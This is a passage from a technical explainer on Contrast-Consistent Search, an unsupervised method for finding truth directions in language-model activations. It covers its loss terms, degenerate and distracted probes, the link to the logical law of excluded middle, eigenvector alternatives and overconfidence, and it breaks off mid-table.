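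When Matta and colleagues measured confidence by how often 16 sampled answers agreed, the model broke this rule on 31% of questions. The rate was as low as 4.9% with confidence scores taken directly from the model's output, but only because most of those scores were close to 1. The direct scores were also poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. They ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 83% for the sampling method and 50% by chance. Matta and colleagues therefore report coherence alongside separate measures of whether confidence tracks the truth.

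### Training on coherence

Several 2026 papers propose training language models to be more coherent. Andrews suggests penalizing a model by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against its probabilities. This penalty would be one term among others in the training objective, because a coherent model's probabilities could still be arbitrary.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar argument for consistency in general, including consistency between a model's behaviour and its descriptions of that behaviour. They warn that a model could avoid contradicting itself by becoming overly cautious. One remedy is to combine the consistency term with ordinary training on correct answers or human feedback. The other is to apply the term to an already trained model and penalise large changes, so that the model keeps what it has learned.

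Dragonevskiy tested this in practice on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The training loss rewarded correct answers to factual questions and penalised the profit available from two kinds of bets. The first kind profits when the probabilities of a statement and its negation don't sum to 1, and the second when the same statement gets different probabilities in different question formats. Answering 0.5 to every question leaves no profit from either kind of bet.

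The penalty reduced the median profit from negation bets on new statements from 0.237 to 0.003. But in two of the four runs, the model's accuracy on a reasoning test fell to chance. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse, one in which every probability was 0.5 and one in which the probabilities were extreme and consistent but unrelated to the truth. Both occurred even though the loss also included correct answers to other questions.

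Dragonevskiy then used a weaker betting penalty and added a Brier penalty on the statements in the bets whose truth was known. Eight of ten runs met the standard for avoiding collapse, and one of the other two narrowly missed it. Average accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% without the betting penalty. Four more runs with the original betting penalty also kept their accuracy. The same settings were less reliable on a 7-billion-parameter model, where one run in four collapsed.

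The coherence conditions in other proposals differ in how much they exclude. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) trains a model's short-range predictions to match its long-range ones. This encourages the model's beliefs to form a martingale, meaning its expected future probability equals its current one. A model that always answered 0.5 would satisfy that condition.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead requires a training objective with only one best solution, the Bayesian posterior. These are the probabilities that result from updating a starting assignment on all the data. The uniform assignment might be a reasonable starting point, but it would no longer be optimal once the data favoured some worlds over others.

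These safeguards rely on correct answers, data about the world, or what a model has already learned. A probe trained without labels has no correct answers to learn from, and because it starts from a random direction, it has no earlier knowledge to preserve.

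## What does the confidence term change?

CCS adds a second term to the training loss to rule out the trivial probe. This term, the confidence loss, is the square of the smaller of the two outputs for a contrast pair:

L_conf = min{p(x+), p(x−)}²

The full CCS loss adds the two terms and averages the result over all n training pairs:

L_CCS = (1/n) Σ ( [p(x+) + p(x−) − 1]² + min{p(x+), p(x−)}² )

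Here are both terms for six possible pairs of outputs:

| p(x+) | p(x−) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the confidence term, outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 have the highest loss of any coherent pair. Neither term depends on the correct answer, so 0.1 and 0.9 get the same total loss as 0.9 and 0.1.

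When the two outputs are coherent, the total loss is the square of the smaller one, so it falls as the outputs move apart. In the earlier example, weights of 0, 1 and 4 on a perfect truth direction all had zero consistency loss. Their total losses are 0.25, 0.07 and 0.0003, so if a probe puts some weight on that direction, gradient descent now increases it.

### Why CCS needs both terms

Burns and colleagues note that the confidence loss also has a degenerate solution if used alone. The loss is zero whenever either output is 0, so a probe can minimise it by outputting 0 for every text. A probe with θ = 0 and a very negative b comes close. With b = −5, it outputs 0.007 for any text, and its confidence loss is less than 0.0001. It gives both "Yes" and "No" a probability near 0 as the answer to every question, so its consistency loss is 0.97 per pair.

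Each term rules out the other's degenerate solution. The confidence loss is zero only if one output is 0, and the consistency loss is then zero only if the other is 1. The full loss is therefore zero only if the outputs are 1 and 0, in either order. As Schouten and Bloem point out, a sigmoid would need an infinite input to produce these values. A probe that places the two texts of every pair at exactly opposite points can always lower its loss by scaling up its weights.

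Scoville, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way*, developed a related probe that needs no consistency loss. Its last step, called a softmax, rescales the two outputs so that they always sum to 1. The confidence loss then depends on a single probability p:

min{p, 1 − p}^β

Scoville and colleagues set the exponent β to 0.3, whereas CCS uses 2. With an exponent of 2, the pull towards 0 weakens as p gets smaller: the slope of the loss falls from 1 near p = 0.5 to 0.2 at p = 0.1. With an exponent of 0.3, the slope rises from 0.5 to 1.5 between the same two points. They also needed a second term that rewards uncertainty, because the confidence loss alone made the probabilities collapse to 0 and 1.

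### The best constant probe

Suppose a probe must output the same number k for every text. Its consistency loss is (2k − 1)² and its confidence loss is k², so its total loss is

(2k − 1)² + k² = 5k² − 4k + 1

The derivative, 10k − 4, is zero at k = 0.4, where the loss is 0.2. Reducing both outputs from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the consistency loss by 0.04 but lowers the confidence loss by 0.09.

The best constant probe is therefore slightly incoherent. If its outputs were betting prices, someone could buy bets on "Yes" and "No" for 0.4 each and collect 1 whichever was correct, for a guaranteed profit of 0.2. The probe also remains uninformative, because the average that CCS uses to choose an answer is 0.5 for any constant k.

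CCS gives the two terms equal weight. Multiplying the confidence loss by a weight w changes the total to (2k − 1)² + wk². The best constant is then

k = 2/(4 + w)

and its loss is w/(4 + w).

| Weight w | Best constant k | Sum of the two outputs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Any positive weight w on the confidence term gives some incoherent constant a lower loss than 0.5. As w grows, the best constant approaches 0, the degenerate solution of the confidence loss alone.

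Any positive weight w on the confidence term, however small, makes 0 and 1 the optimal outputs for a probe that can tell the two texts apart. If the probe's outputs are coherent and the smaller one is p, the loss is wp², which is lowest at p = 0.

Training is unlikely to stop at the constant probe. If the outputs for a pair change from 0.4 and 0.4 to 0.39 and 0.41, their sum stays the same but the smaller one falls, which reduces the loss from 0.2 to 0.192. The reduction is the same whichever output falls. Starting from θ = 0, a small step in any direction along which paired texts differ will lower the average loss, even if the difference has nothing to do with truth.

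A loss of 0.2 is a useful benchmark, because a probe with a higher loss does worse than one that ignores its input. But a probe with a much lower loss may still not detect truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained CCS probes with a small hidden layer on activations from LLaMA 30b, using pairs of statements and their negations. One probe had a loss of 0.003 but an accuracy of only 57%. Its average output was 0.99 for statements without a negation and 0.01 for negated ones, although only about half the statements in each group were true. It had mostly learned to detect negation, even though the researchers had centred the two groups separately to prevent this.

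### The downward bias and its correction

Constant outputs of 0.4 and 0.6 are equally far from 0.5 and equally incoherent, but the loss is 0.20 for 0.4 and 0.40 for 0.6. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this difference to the confidence loss, which rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. They see no reason to want this downward bias.

The bias also affects probes that distinguish between the two answers. Let g be the gap between the larger and smaller outputs. If the outputs are coherent, the loss is 0.25(1 − g)². Lowering both outputs by the same amount keeps the gap unchanged and can reduce the loss to 0.2(1 − g)². The outputs then sum to 0.8 + 0.2g, which is less than 1 unless g = 1.

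For example, outputs of 0.7 and 0.3 have a gap of 0.4 and a loss of 0.09. Lowering both by 0.06, to 0.64 and 0.24, reduces the loss to 0.072. The gap doesn't change, and the averaged output depends only on p(x+) − p(x−), so it stays at 0.7 if "Yes" has the higher output. The shift makes the separate outputs harder to interpret as probabilities but doesn't change the answer.

Once the loss is minimized for a given gap between the two outputs of a pair, it depends only on the size of that gap. This fits the observation by Fry and colleagues that CCS encourages a larger gap.

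The bias also means that a probe and its mirror image, which replaces every output p with 1 − p, have the same loss only if the outputs for each pair sum to 1. Outputs of 0.8 and 0.4 have a loss of 0.20, but their mirror image, 0.2 and 0.6, has a loss of 0.08. The mirror image has the lower loss because its outputs sum to less than 1, which is not evidence of which text is true.

Farquhar and colleagues correct the bias with a symmetric confidence loss:

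L_sym = min{p(x+), p(x−), 1 − p(x+), 1 − p(x−)}²

The confidence term is the squared distance from the more extreme of the two outputs to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.

| Outputs | Original confidence loss | Symmetric confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 |

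The two versions give the same loss whenever the outputs are coherent. Under the symmetric version, the constants with the lowest total loss are 0.4 and 0.6, at 0.2 each. A constant 0.5 still has a loss of 0.25, so the correction removes the preference for low outputs but not the advantage of being slightly incoherent. Mirror images now always have the same loss. Farquhar and colleagues use this to prove that probes with entirely different answers can score equally well.

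When used alone, the symmetric confidence loss has more degenerate solutions than the original. For example, if the weights of the earlier probe for cat or snake questions were multiplied by a large number, the probe would output nearly 1 for both cat texts and nearly 0 for both snake texts. The symmetric loss would be almost zero for both pairs, while the original would be almost 1 for the cat pair. With the symmetric version, only the consistency loss would penalize this probe.

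### Is the confidence loss a law of logic?

Burns and colleagues also interpret the confidence loss as enforcing a second consistency property, the law of excluded middle, which they describe as every statement being either true or false. If this interpretation is right, both CCS terms would come from logic, and a separate preference for confident answers would be unnecessary.

The law of excluded middle is that "A or not A" is true for any statement A, so coherent probabilities must assign it 1. Since A and "not A" cannot both be true, their separate probabilities must add up to 1. The consistency loss already enforces this requirement. Outputs of 0.7 and 0.3 satisfy it, and so do 0.5 and 0.5.

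The confidence loss still penalises these outputs, by 0.09 and 0.25. A coherent probe can avoid the penalty only if it is certain of A or of "not A". The law of excluded middle doesn't require such certainty. Before a fair coin is tossed, we can be certain that it will land heads or not land heads without being certain of either.

Taken by itself, the confidence loss is closer to the law of non-contradiction, that A and "not A" are not both true. It is zero whenever the probe is certain that at least one of them is false. That includes outputs of 0 and 0, which amount to rejecting both and so violate excluded middle. To require certainty that at least one is true, the loss would have to use the larger output:

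(1 − max{p(x+), p(x−)})²

For coherent outputs this equals the confidence loss, because the larger output is 1 minus the smaller.

Scoville and colleagues interpret their version of the term as encoding that the two answers are mutually exclusive. They treat equal probabilities as a failure of mutual exclusion, but mutually exclusive outcomes can be equally likely, as heads and tails are in a fair coin toss. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) presents the term as maximising the information a probe extracts. However, a probe that assigned 1 to one answer and 0 to the other at random for each question would have zero loss and extract no information about the answers.

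### Truth, certainty and questions without a definite answer

The wording that Burns and colleagues use, that every statement is true or false, describes what philosophers call bivalence. Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- **Excluded middle:** "A or not A" is true.
- **Bivalence:** A is true or "not A" is true.
- **Certainty:** the probe gives a probability of 1 to A or to "not A".

Philosophers disagree about whether the first claim implies the second. *Aristotelian indeterminacy and the open future* describes a standard interpretation of Aristotle on which it is true that an undecided future event will or will not happen, but neither alternative is true yet.

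Vague words raise a similar problem. *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* discusses Joe, a borderline case of being rich, and denies that "Joe is rich or Joe is not rich" implies a definite fact about whether he is rich. Field (1998), in *Re: LEM and determinate truth value*, describes a common way to reject this implication, which counts a statement as true only if it is true on every acceptable interpretation of its words. "Joe is rich" is true on some interpretations of "rich" and false on others, but "Joe is rich or Joe is not rich" is true on all.

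CCS avoids much of this dispute because Burns and colleagues restrict it to questions with a well-defined answer, such as whether 22 + 59 = 237. According to Rumfitt's *Bivalence and Determinacy*, the classic argument for bivalence does work for determinate statements, provided one accepts excluded middle and reasoning by cases.

For these questions, the excluded-middle interpretation has some merit as a description of the truth. The consistency loss is zero for any weighted average of the two possible worlds, (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the full CCS loss is zero only for the worlds themselves, one of which is actual. A probe that recorded the correct truth values would therefore have zero loss. So would a probe that recorded a model's beliefs, if the model definitely accepted or rejected every statement. For such a model, an output of 0.7 would be an error in the probe, and it would make sense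 to penalise it.

The interpretation fails if the model is uncertain, even when the question has a definite answer. For example, if a model assigns probability 0.5 to the number of stars in the Milky Way being even, a probe that accurately reported this probability would get the highest loss possible for coherent outputs.

Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this objection with probe outputs of 0.6 and 0.4. Changing them to 0.99 and 0.01 reduces the loss from 0.16 to 0.0001, whatever probabilities the model itself assigns, so training pushes the probe towards overconfidence. They conclude that CCS can at best identify which statements a model believes, not how strongly it believes them.

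The penalty falls mainly on uncertain questions. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.99 to its answer to one question and 0.6 to its answer to another. A probe that reports both probabilities accurately has an average loss of 0.08, almost all of it from the second question. A probe that outputs 0.99 for both has an average loss of 0.0001. This second probe gives the same answers but hides the difference in the model's confidence.

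Restricting the questions to those the model can answer with certainty would avoid the objection, but part of the appeal of training without labels is that the statements can be unsettled or ambiguous. Levinstein and Herrmann's examples of debatable or ambiguous statements include "France is hexagonal" and the claim that a $15 minimum wage would increase unemployment. The first may have no definite truth value, and a model could reasonably be unsure about the second. Burns and colleagues leave questions without clear-cut answers to future work.

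## Which direction does the confidence term make the probe find?

The confidence term excludes the probe that outputs 0.5 for everything, but that doesn't fully account for CCS's accuracy, because consistency-only probes are still less accurate than CCS when that probe is excluded by other means. The term also tends to make the probe use whichever direction in the activations varies most, which is not always the truth direction.

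### Training with one term at a time

Schouten and Bloem trained probes on layer 16 of Llama-2-7b with the full CCS loss and with each term alone, using the symmetric version of the confidence loss. In some runs they excluded the trivial probe directly, by fixing the length of θ at 1 and removing the null space from the data. The table gives mean accuracies over 30 random starting points.

| Training loss | IMDB film reviews | Amazon reviews | Cities | Spanish–English translation |
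|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both terms | 87% | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| Confidence only | 81% | 94% | 98% | 96% |
| Consistency only | 60% | 67% | 70% | 64% |
| Consistency only, trivial probe excluded | 58% | 64% | 67% | 74% |
| Both terms, trivial probe excluded | 87% | 94% | 99% | 99% |

Removing the confidence term reduced accuracy far more than removing the consistency term did. The consistency term mainly made the results more reliable. On IMDB, the standard deviation across starting points was 9 points with confidence alone and less than 1 with both terms.

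Schouten and Bloem ran this comparison only on datasets where CCS already worked well, so we can't infer from it whether confidence alone would work on harder ones.

### Why confidence favours high variance

A probe outputs σ(z), where z = θ·φ(x), so its output is confident only when z is far from 0. Training can move z away from 0 by making θ longer or by turning it towards a direction in which the activations vary more.

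Suppose the two texts of each pair lie at 2 and −2 along one direction, and at 0.5 and −0.5 along another. With a θ of length 2, the first direction gives outputs of 0.98 and 0.02, and the second gives 0.73 and 0.27. Both pairs of outputs are perfectly consistent, but the confidence loss is 0.0003 for the first and 0.07 for the second. If the length of θ is fixed, the only way to reduce the loss is to turn θ towards the direction with the wider spread.

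The directions with the widest spread are the first principal components, which consistency-only probes on IMDB almost entirely missed. Schouten and Bloem found that adding the confidence term turned θ towards them. With the confidence term alone, the average cosine similarity between θ and the first component was over 0.5. Identical directions have a cosine similarity of 1. For a random direction among Llama-2-7b's 4,096 dimensions, the magnitude would typically be 0.01 or 0.02.

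High variance can help accuracy because of how researchers construct contrast pairs. The two texts in a pair differ only in the answer, so after centring removes the effect of the answer word itself, the difference in truth is often one of the largest remaining differences.

### Why confidence alone does not collapse

The confidence loss has a degenerate solution in which the probe outputs nearly 0 for every text. This requires a very negative b, but Schouten and Bloem's probes have no b. Centring also makes z average 0 over the "Yes" texts and over the "No" texts, so the values in either group cannot all be negative, and weights that push some outputs towards 0 must push others towards 1.

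This still leaves probes that are confident about the wrong thing. In the earlier example with cats and snakes, true and false texts lay at 1 and −1 along one direction, and cats and snakes at 2 and −2 along another. Here are the average losses for a probe with a weight of 2 on either direction:

| | Truth probe | Animal probe |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs for the cat pair | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.98 and 0.98 |
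| Outputs for the snake pair | 0.12 and 0.88 | 0.02 and 0.02 |
| Original confidence loss | 0.014 | 0.48 |
| Symmetric confidence loss | 0.014 | 0.0003 |
| Consistency loss | 0 | 0.93 |

The original confidence loss is low only when every pair has an output near 0, so with centred data and no bias term b, it is already lower for probes that separate the two texts. The symmetric version gives the animal probe the lower loss because the animals are further apart. The ablation used the symmetric version, so the high accuracy of its confidence-only probes depended on truth (or sentiment, for reviews) varying a lot in those datasets.

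### Consistency relative to variance

The consistency term, by contrast, can favour directions that barely vary. Schouten and Bloem's remedy is to compare the sum z+ + z− with the overall spread along the direction. One version of their measure is a ratio, with each sum taken over all pairs:

R = Σ(z+ + z−)² / Σ(z+² + z−²)

R is 0 if the two texts of every pair are exact opposites and 2 if they always coincide. The other version subtracts the spread instead of dividing by it:

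D = Σ(z+ + z−)² − Σ(z+² + z−²) = 2Σ z+z−

D is most negative when the two texts are far from 0 and on opposite sides. Three directions, with one pair each, show how the measures differ from the consistency loss:

| Direction | z+ | z− | Consistency loss | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separates the texts, unevenly | 3 | −2 | 0.005 | 0.08 | −12 |
| Detects the animal | 2 | 2 | 0.58 | 2 | 8 |
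| Barely varies | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.000025 | 2 | 0.0002 |

Unlike the consistency loss, R and D are both lowest for the direction that separates the texts.

Finding the direction with the lowest D is an eigenvalue problem. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or reverses without turning it, and the eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. If the rows of X₊ and X₋ are the centred "Yes" and "No" activations, the problem is

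(X₊ᵀX₋ + X₋ᵀX₊)v = νv

For an eigenvector v of length 1, the eigenvalue ν equals D along that direction. The best direction is therefore the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue, which standard software can calculate directly. This calculation needs no random starting points or confidence term. The trivial probe is not a risk, because v cannot have zero length and a direction in the null space has a D of 0, so any direction with a negative D is better.

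Schouten and Bloem compared this method with CCS and another method from Burns and colleagues, which takes the first principal component of the differences between paired activations. They used activations from the answer word and from the full stop after it. In SNLI, as in RTE, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In COPA, the task is to choose the more plausible cause or effect of an event.

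| Dataset and token | CCS, lowest to highest | First component of differences | Lowest D |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, answer | 86–88% | 87% | 87% |
| Cities, full stop | 98–99% | 51% | 99% |
| SNLI, answer | 49–90% | 77% | 82% |
| COPA, answer | 51–68% | 54% | 53% |

The eigenvector matched CCS where CCS was reliable, and fell within the range of CCS results where those depended on the starting point. The results for R were usually similar.

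The cities result shows the risk of favouring variance. At the full stop, the differences varied most along a direction that was useless for telling true statements from false ones. The second component, with less variance, was 97% accurate.

### The midpoint-displacement loss

Two years earlier, Fry and colleagues also tried to work out what CCS optimises. They observed that CCS rewards a large gap between the two outputs of a pair, and that the sigmoid limits this gap when both values of z are far from 0 on the same side. For example, values of 1 and −1 give outputs of 0.73 and 0.27, while 5 and 3, which are equally far apart, give 0.99 and 0.95. CCS should therefore favour a direction that separates the two texts while keeping their midpoint close to 0.

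Their midpoint-displacement loss expresses this without a sigmoid. With θ fixed at length 1, it is

L_MD = (λ − 1)·mean[(z+ − z−)²] + λ·mean[(z+ + z−)²]

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between the two aims. Expanding the squares shows how this loss relates to the other methods:

L_MD = (2λ − 1)·mean[z+² + z−²] + 2·mean[z+z−]

At λ = 0, minimising the loss gives the first principal component of the differences. At λ = 1, the loss depends only on the midpoint, which is close to training on consistency alone. At λ = ½, the variance term disappears and the loss is Schouten and Bloem's D, averaged over the pairs. A smaller λ adds a reward for variance, and a larger λ adds a penalty.

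Fry and colleagues tested the loss on five datasets with activations from DeBERTa, GPT-Neo and the two parts of UnifiedQA. They chose one λ to resemble CCS and another to maximise accuracy.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Cosine similarity to CCS probes |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 71.1% | 0.78 |
| Midpoint-displacement, λ chosen to resemble CCS | 71.8% | 0.63 |
| Midpoint-displacement, λ chosen for accuracy | 75.6% | 0.38 |
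| First component of differences | 73.1% | 0.17 |
| Random directions | 63.9% | 0.02 |
| Supervised probe | 86.7% | 0.36 |

CCS probes have a similarity of only 0.78 to one another because different starting points lead to different directions. A similarity of 0.63 is high by that standard, so the loss is a fair approximation of CCS. Fry and colleagues used labels to choose the other λ, so its 4.5-point gain does not count as an improvement in training without labels.

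With DeBERTa, the random directions averaged 72.9% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for CCS. This suggests that much of the accuracy comes from the paired data rather than from the loss. Emmons (2023) had similarly argued in *Contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of contrast consistent search* that standard unsupervised methods do about as well as CCS once they have contrast pairs. Farquhar and colleagues report that the principal-component method reached 97% to 98% of CCS's accuracy in the original experiments.

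### Any yes–no feature can have zero loss

Accuracy on a benchmark shows only that a direction matches the labels there. Farquhar and colleagues proved that the loss itself does not favour truth.

A probe can follow any yes–no rule about the questions and still have zero consistency loss. Their first theorem adds that its confidence loss can be zero too. If h(q) is the 0 or 1 that the rule assigns to question q, the probe is

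p(x+) = h(q) and p(x−) = 1 − h(q)

The probe's two outputs sum to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. The averaged output is h(q), so the probe's answers follow the rule h exactly. The confidence term doesn't exclude any such probe, because each one is as confident as possible.

Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers probes with any outputs. Given a probe and any rule for answering the questions, we can build a new probe by replacing both outputs p with 1 − p wherever the probe's answer differs from the rule's. With the symmetric confidence loss, this replacement doesn't change the total loss. For example, outputs of 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.2 and 0.7, and the loss is 0.05 in both cases. The new probe therefore follows the rule on every question and has the same loss as the original.

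To follow such a rule, a probe for cats must give a high output to "Yes" and a low one to "No" when the question is about cats, and the reverse when it is about snakes. This combination of answer and topic is called an exclusive or (XOR), and a linear probe can detect it only if the language model's activations represent the XOR along a direction of its own.

Marks doubted that models would do this for unrelated features and tested it in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*. Marks took statements about the locations of cities, and the negations of those statements, and put "Alice:" in front of half and "Bob:" in front of the rest. A linear probe on layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B could detect the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains a negation", although the model has no obvious use for it. The probe could still detect it after Marks centred the negated and unnegated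 statements separately, as CCS does with "Yes" and "No". Every XOR Marks tried was detectable with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. Another researcher tried a similar test on a different model and reached at most 75%.

Better centring would not solve the problem, because truth in a contrast pair is also an XOR, of the real answer and the final word. "Are cats mammals? Yes" is true if the two match. Removing every XOR that involves the final word would remove truth as well.

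### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether training finds such features. They trained probes from 50 random starting points on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using prompts that asked whether an IMDB film review was positive or negative. They then added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest.

CCS and two standard clustering methods identified the sentiment well with the ordinary prompts, but their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50% with the added words. The clustering methods sorted the reviews by the added word instead, as did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

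In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews and then gave her opinion of the review, chosen at random as positive or negative. CCS probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that such a probe may not represent anyone's opinion, since it could just detect whether the last word of the prompt matches the word attributed to Alice.

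In another experiment, the prompt gave examples in which Alice, an anti-capitalist, deliberately misclassified texts about companies, but it never stated her view of the text in question. Almost half the CCS probes then gave the wrong answer on texts about companies while doing well on other topics. The clustering methods remained accurate.

The methods did not always find the distraction instead of the answer. When Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" and "Shed" to a topic-classification dataset, the correct answer remained the more prominent feature in Chinchilla's activations, and the clustering methods found it. CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the added word. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, was also more resistant to distraction, and Alice's opinion had to appear about five times before it had a clear effect.

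Farquhar and colleagues reported every CCS run, whereas Burns and colleagues kept only the lowest-loss run out of ten. Choosing by loss would help only if a probe that found truth had a lower loss than one that found the distraction, and the theorems give no reason to expect that.

Canavan and colleagues found the same pattern with less artificial features. They tested CCS and other methods, including some that only use prompts, on Llama 3.1 8B. When they added a character's agreement to one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation usually changed it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. They suggest that the model represents agreement more prominently than punctuation or tense.

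Another experiment used political statements with separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked for factual correctness, the predictions of nearly every method matched political leaning better, so asking about truth was not enough to make it the most prominent feature.

### Failures on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann used data with no added distraction. They built contrast pairs from simple statements about science and companies, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Linear CCS probes on three late layers of LLaMA 30b had losses of only 0.002 to 0.004, but their accuracy was 53% to 56%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

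Levinstein and Herrmann's probes with a hidden layer had mostly learned to detect negation on two of the three layers. On the third, the probes were no more accurate, and they reached a low loss in some other way that Levinstein and Herrmann could not identify.

Levinstein and Herrmann also give a general argument that coherence cannot isolate truth. For any property, such as being commonly believed, the probability that a statement is true and has the property and the probability that it is false or lacks the property must sum to 1. A probe could therefore track whether a statement is "true and commonly believed" and still be perfectly coherent.

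This alternative is harder to learn than it sounds, because a probe that tested whether each text in a pair was true and commonly believed would give both texts low outputs whenever the fact was obscure, and those outputs would not sum to 1. To stay consistent, the probe would have to apply one test to the plain statement and the opposite test to its negation. Marks's results suggest that activations may contain combinations of this kind, but they do not show that CCS would find this one.

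The probes fail on negations for only some models. As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". This worsened the scores for models whose probes had separated safe statements from harmful ones, as we would expect if those probes responded to the meaning of the negation rather than to the presence of an extra word.

### When truth is the prominent feature

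The best reply to these objections is that truth may often be prominent enough for CCS to find. Burns and colleagues argued that few other features of a language model are consistent across negations. They also found that a probe trained on one task often worked on unrelated ones, that it did not need much data, and that the first principal component of the differences was often a good truth detector. According to *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), the truth direction is generally robust for simple, frequently mentioned facts but can shift when a statement contains a negation. The paper also states that moving activations along this direction makes a model's output more truthful.

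Farquhar and colleagues doubt that consistent features are few enough for researchers to list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. A model can better predict internet text if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of these sets of beliefs would be about as consistent as the model's own, so requiring the probe to satisfy more laws of probability would not single out the model's own.

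Wen and colleagues showed the opposite difficulty with their own label-free method, which looks for labels the model can predict from one another. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, then asked a model which poem was better. The method did no better than guessing because that preference doesn't match anything in how the model evaluates poems. The method can't find a feature that isn't prominent, even if the feature is perfectly consistent.

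Each dataset therefore has to be checked for whether truth is prominent. Schouten and Bloem's eigenvalues offer a partial check that needs no labels. If paired texts differ in exactly one feature, one eigenvalue should stand out from the rest. One did for Amazon reviews, but the eigenvalues were more evenly spread for SNLI, where CCS was unreliable.

Two eigenvalues stood out on COPA. When Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples furthest along the top direction, they found that it separated pleasant answers from unpleasant ones. For instance, one question asks what happened after a host served dinner. The plausible answer is that the guests were gracious, and the implausible one is that they went hungry. The two answers differ in sentiment as well as plausibility, and the difference in sentiment was stronger. The top direction was 53% accurate. The second was 70% accurate, slightly better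 than the best of the 30 CCS probes.

The eigenvalues showed that COPA contained more than one contrast, but Schouten and Bloem needed examples and labels to identify each one. A single large eigenvalue would not prove that the corresponding direction represents truth either, since a prominent enough distraction could produce one.

Data with several planned contrasts can make the directions easier to identify. Schouten and Bloem wrote four statements about each city, naming the right or wrong country with or without a negation, and solved one eigenvalue problem for all four. The top direction separated true statements from false ones. The second separated statements naming the right country from those naming the wrong one, regardless of negation, and the third separated statements with a negation from those without.

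## Why does rewarding confidence produce overconfident probes?

A probe can find the truth direction and still output poor probabilities. The direction of θ determines which answer the probe gives, while the length of θ affects how far its outputs are from 0.5. The confidence term rewards a longer θ whether or not the answers are correct.

### One best output for every question

When a probe's two outputs are coherent, the CCS loss is the square of the smaller output. Suppose a probe picks the right answer to 70% of a certain kind of question. To be calibrated, it should give each answer it picks a probability of 0.7. The loss is then 0.09 per question, while an output of 1 has a loss of zero. Reducing the weight of the confidence term cannot reverse this order.

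A different penalty formula would not solve the problem if it still depended only on a question's outputs, because the same outputs would minimize it for every question. For example, suppose the penalty were the squared distance between the larger output and 0.7. The best value would then be 0.7 for these questions, but also for easier questions that the probe gets right 90% of the time, where it should be 0.9.

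A penalty on all the outputs together could require half of them to be 0.7 and half to be 0.9. But swapping the outputs of two questions would leave this penalty unchanged, so it could not determine which questions should get 0.9.

Trained probes give different outputs for different questions because the activations lie at different points along θ. These differences may reflect how strongly the language model represents each answer. The confidence loss tends to erase them because it pushes hardest on the least certain answers.

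### How the weights grow

Take a pair whose two texts give θ·φ(x) values of 1 and −1, with b = 0. Multiplying θ by a number s moves them to s and −s:

| s | Outputs | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.072 |
| 2 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 0.993 and 0.007 | 0.00004 |

The consistency loss is zero in every row, so the total loss always falls as θ gets longer. The answers stay the same, so a probe that was right 70% of the time with outputs of 0.73 is still right 70% of the time with outputs of 0.993.

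But as s grows, the loss falls more and more slowly, at a rate of 0.106 when s is 1 and only 0.00009 when s is 5. Plain gradient descent would slow down too. Burns and colleagues used AdamW, which adjusts each step for the recent size of the gradient, so the weights can keep growing when the gradient is tiny.

### What limits the growth

Training ends after a fixed number of steps, often 1,000. Weight decay also limits the length of θ, but only weakly. The original settings remove about 10% of the length over 1,000 steps. The CCS implementation in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false model outputs, keeps the same weight decay but uses a learning rate of 0.001 instead of 0.01. AdamW multiplies the weight decay by the learning rate, so the decay would remove only about 1%.

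With unlimited training, the strength of the decay would determine how confident the probe became. As a simplified version, add a penalty of λs²/2 to the confidence loss of the pair above. The best value of s then depends on λ:

| λ | Best s | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
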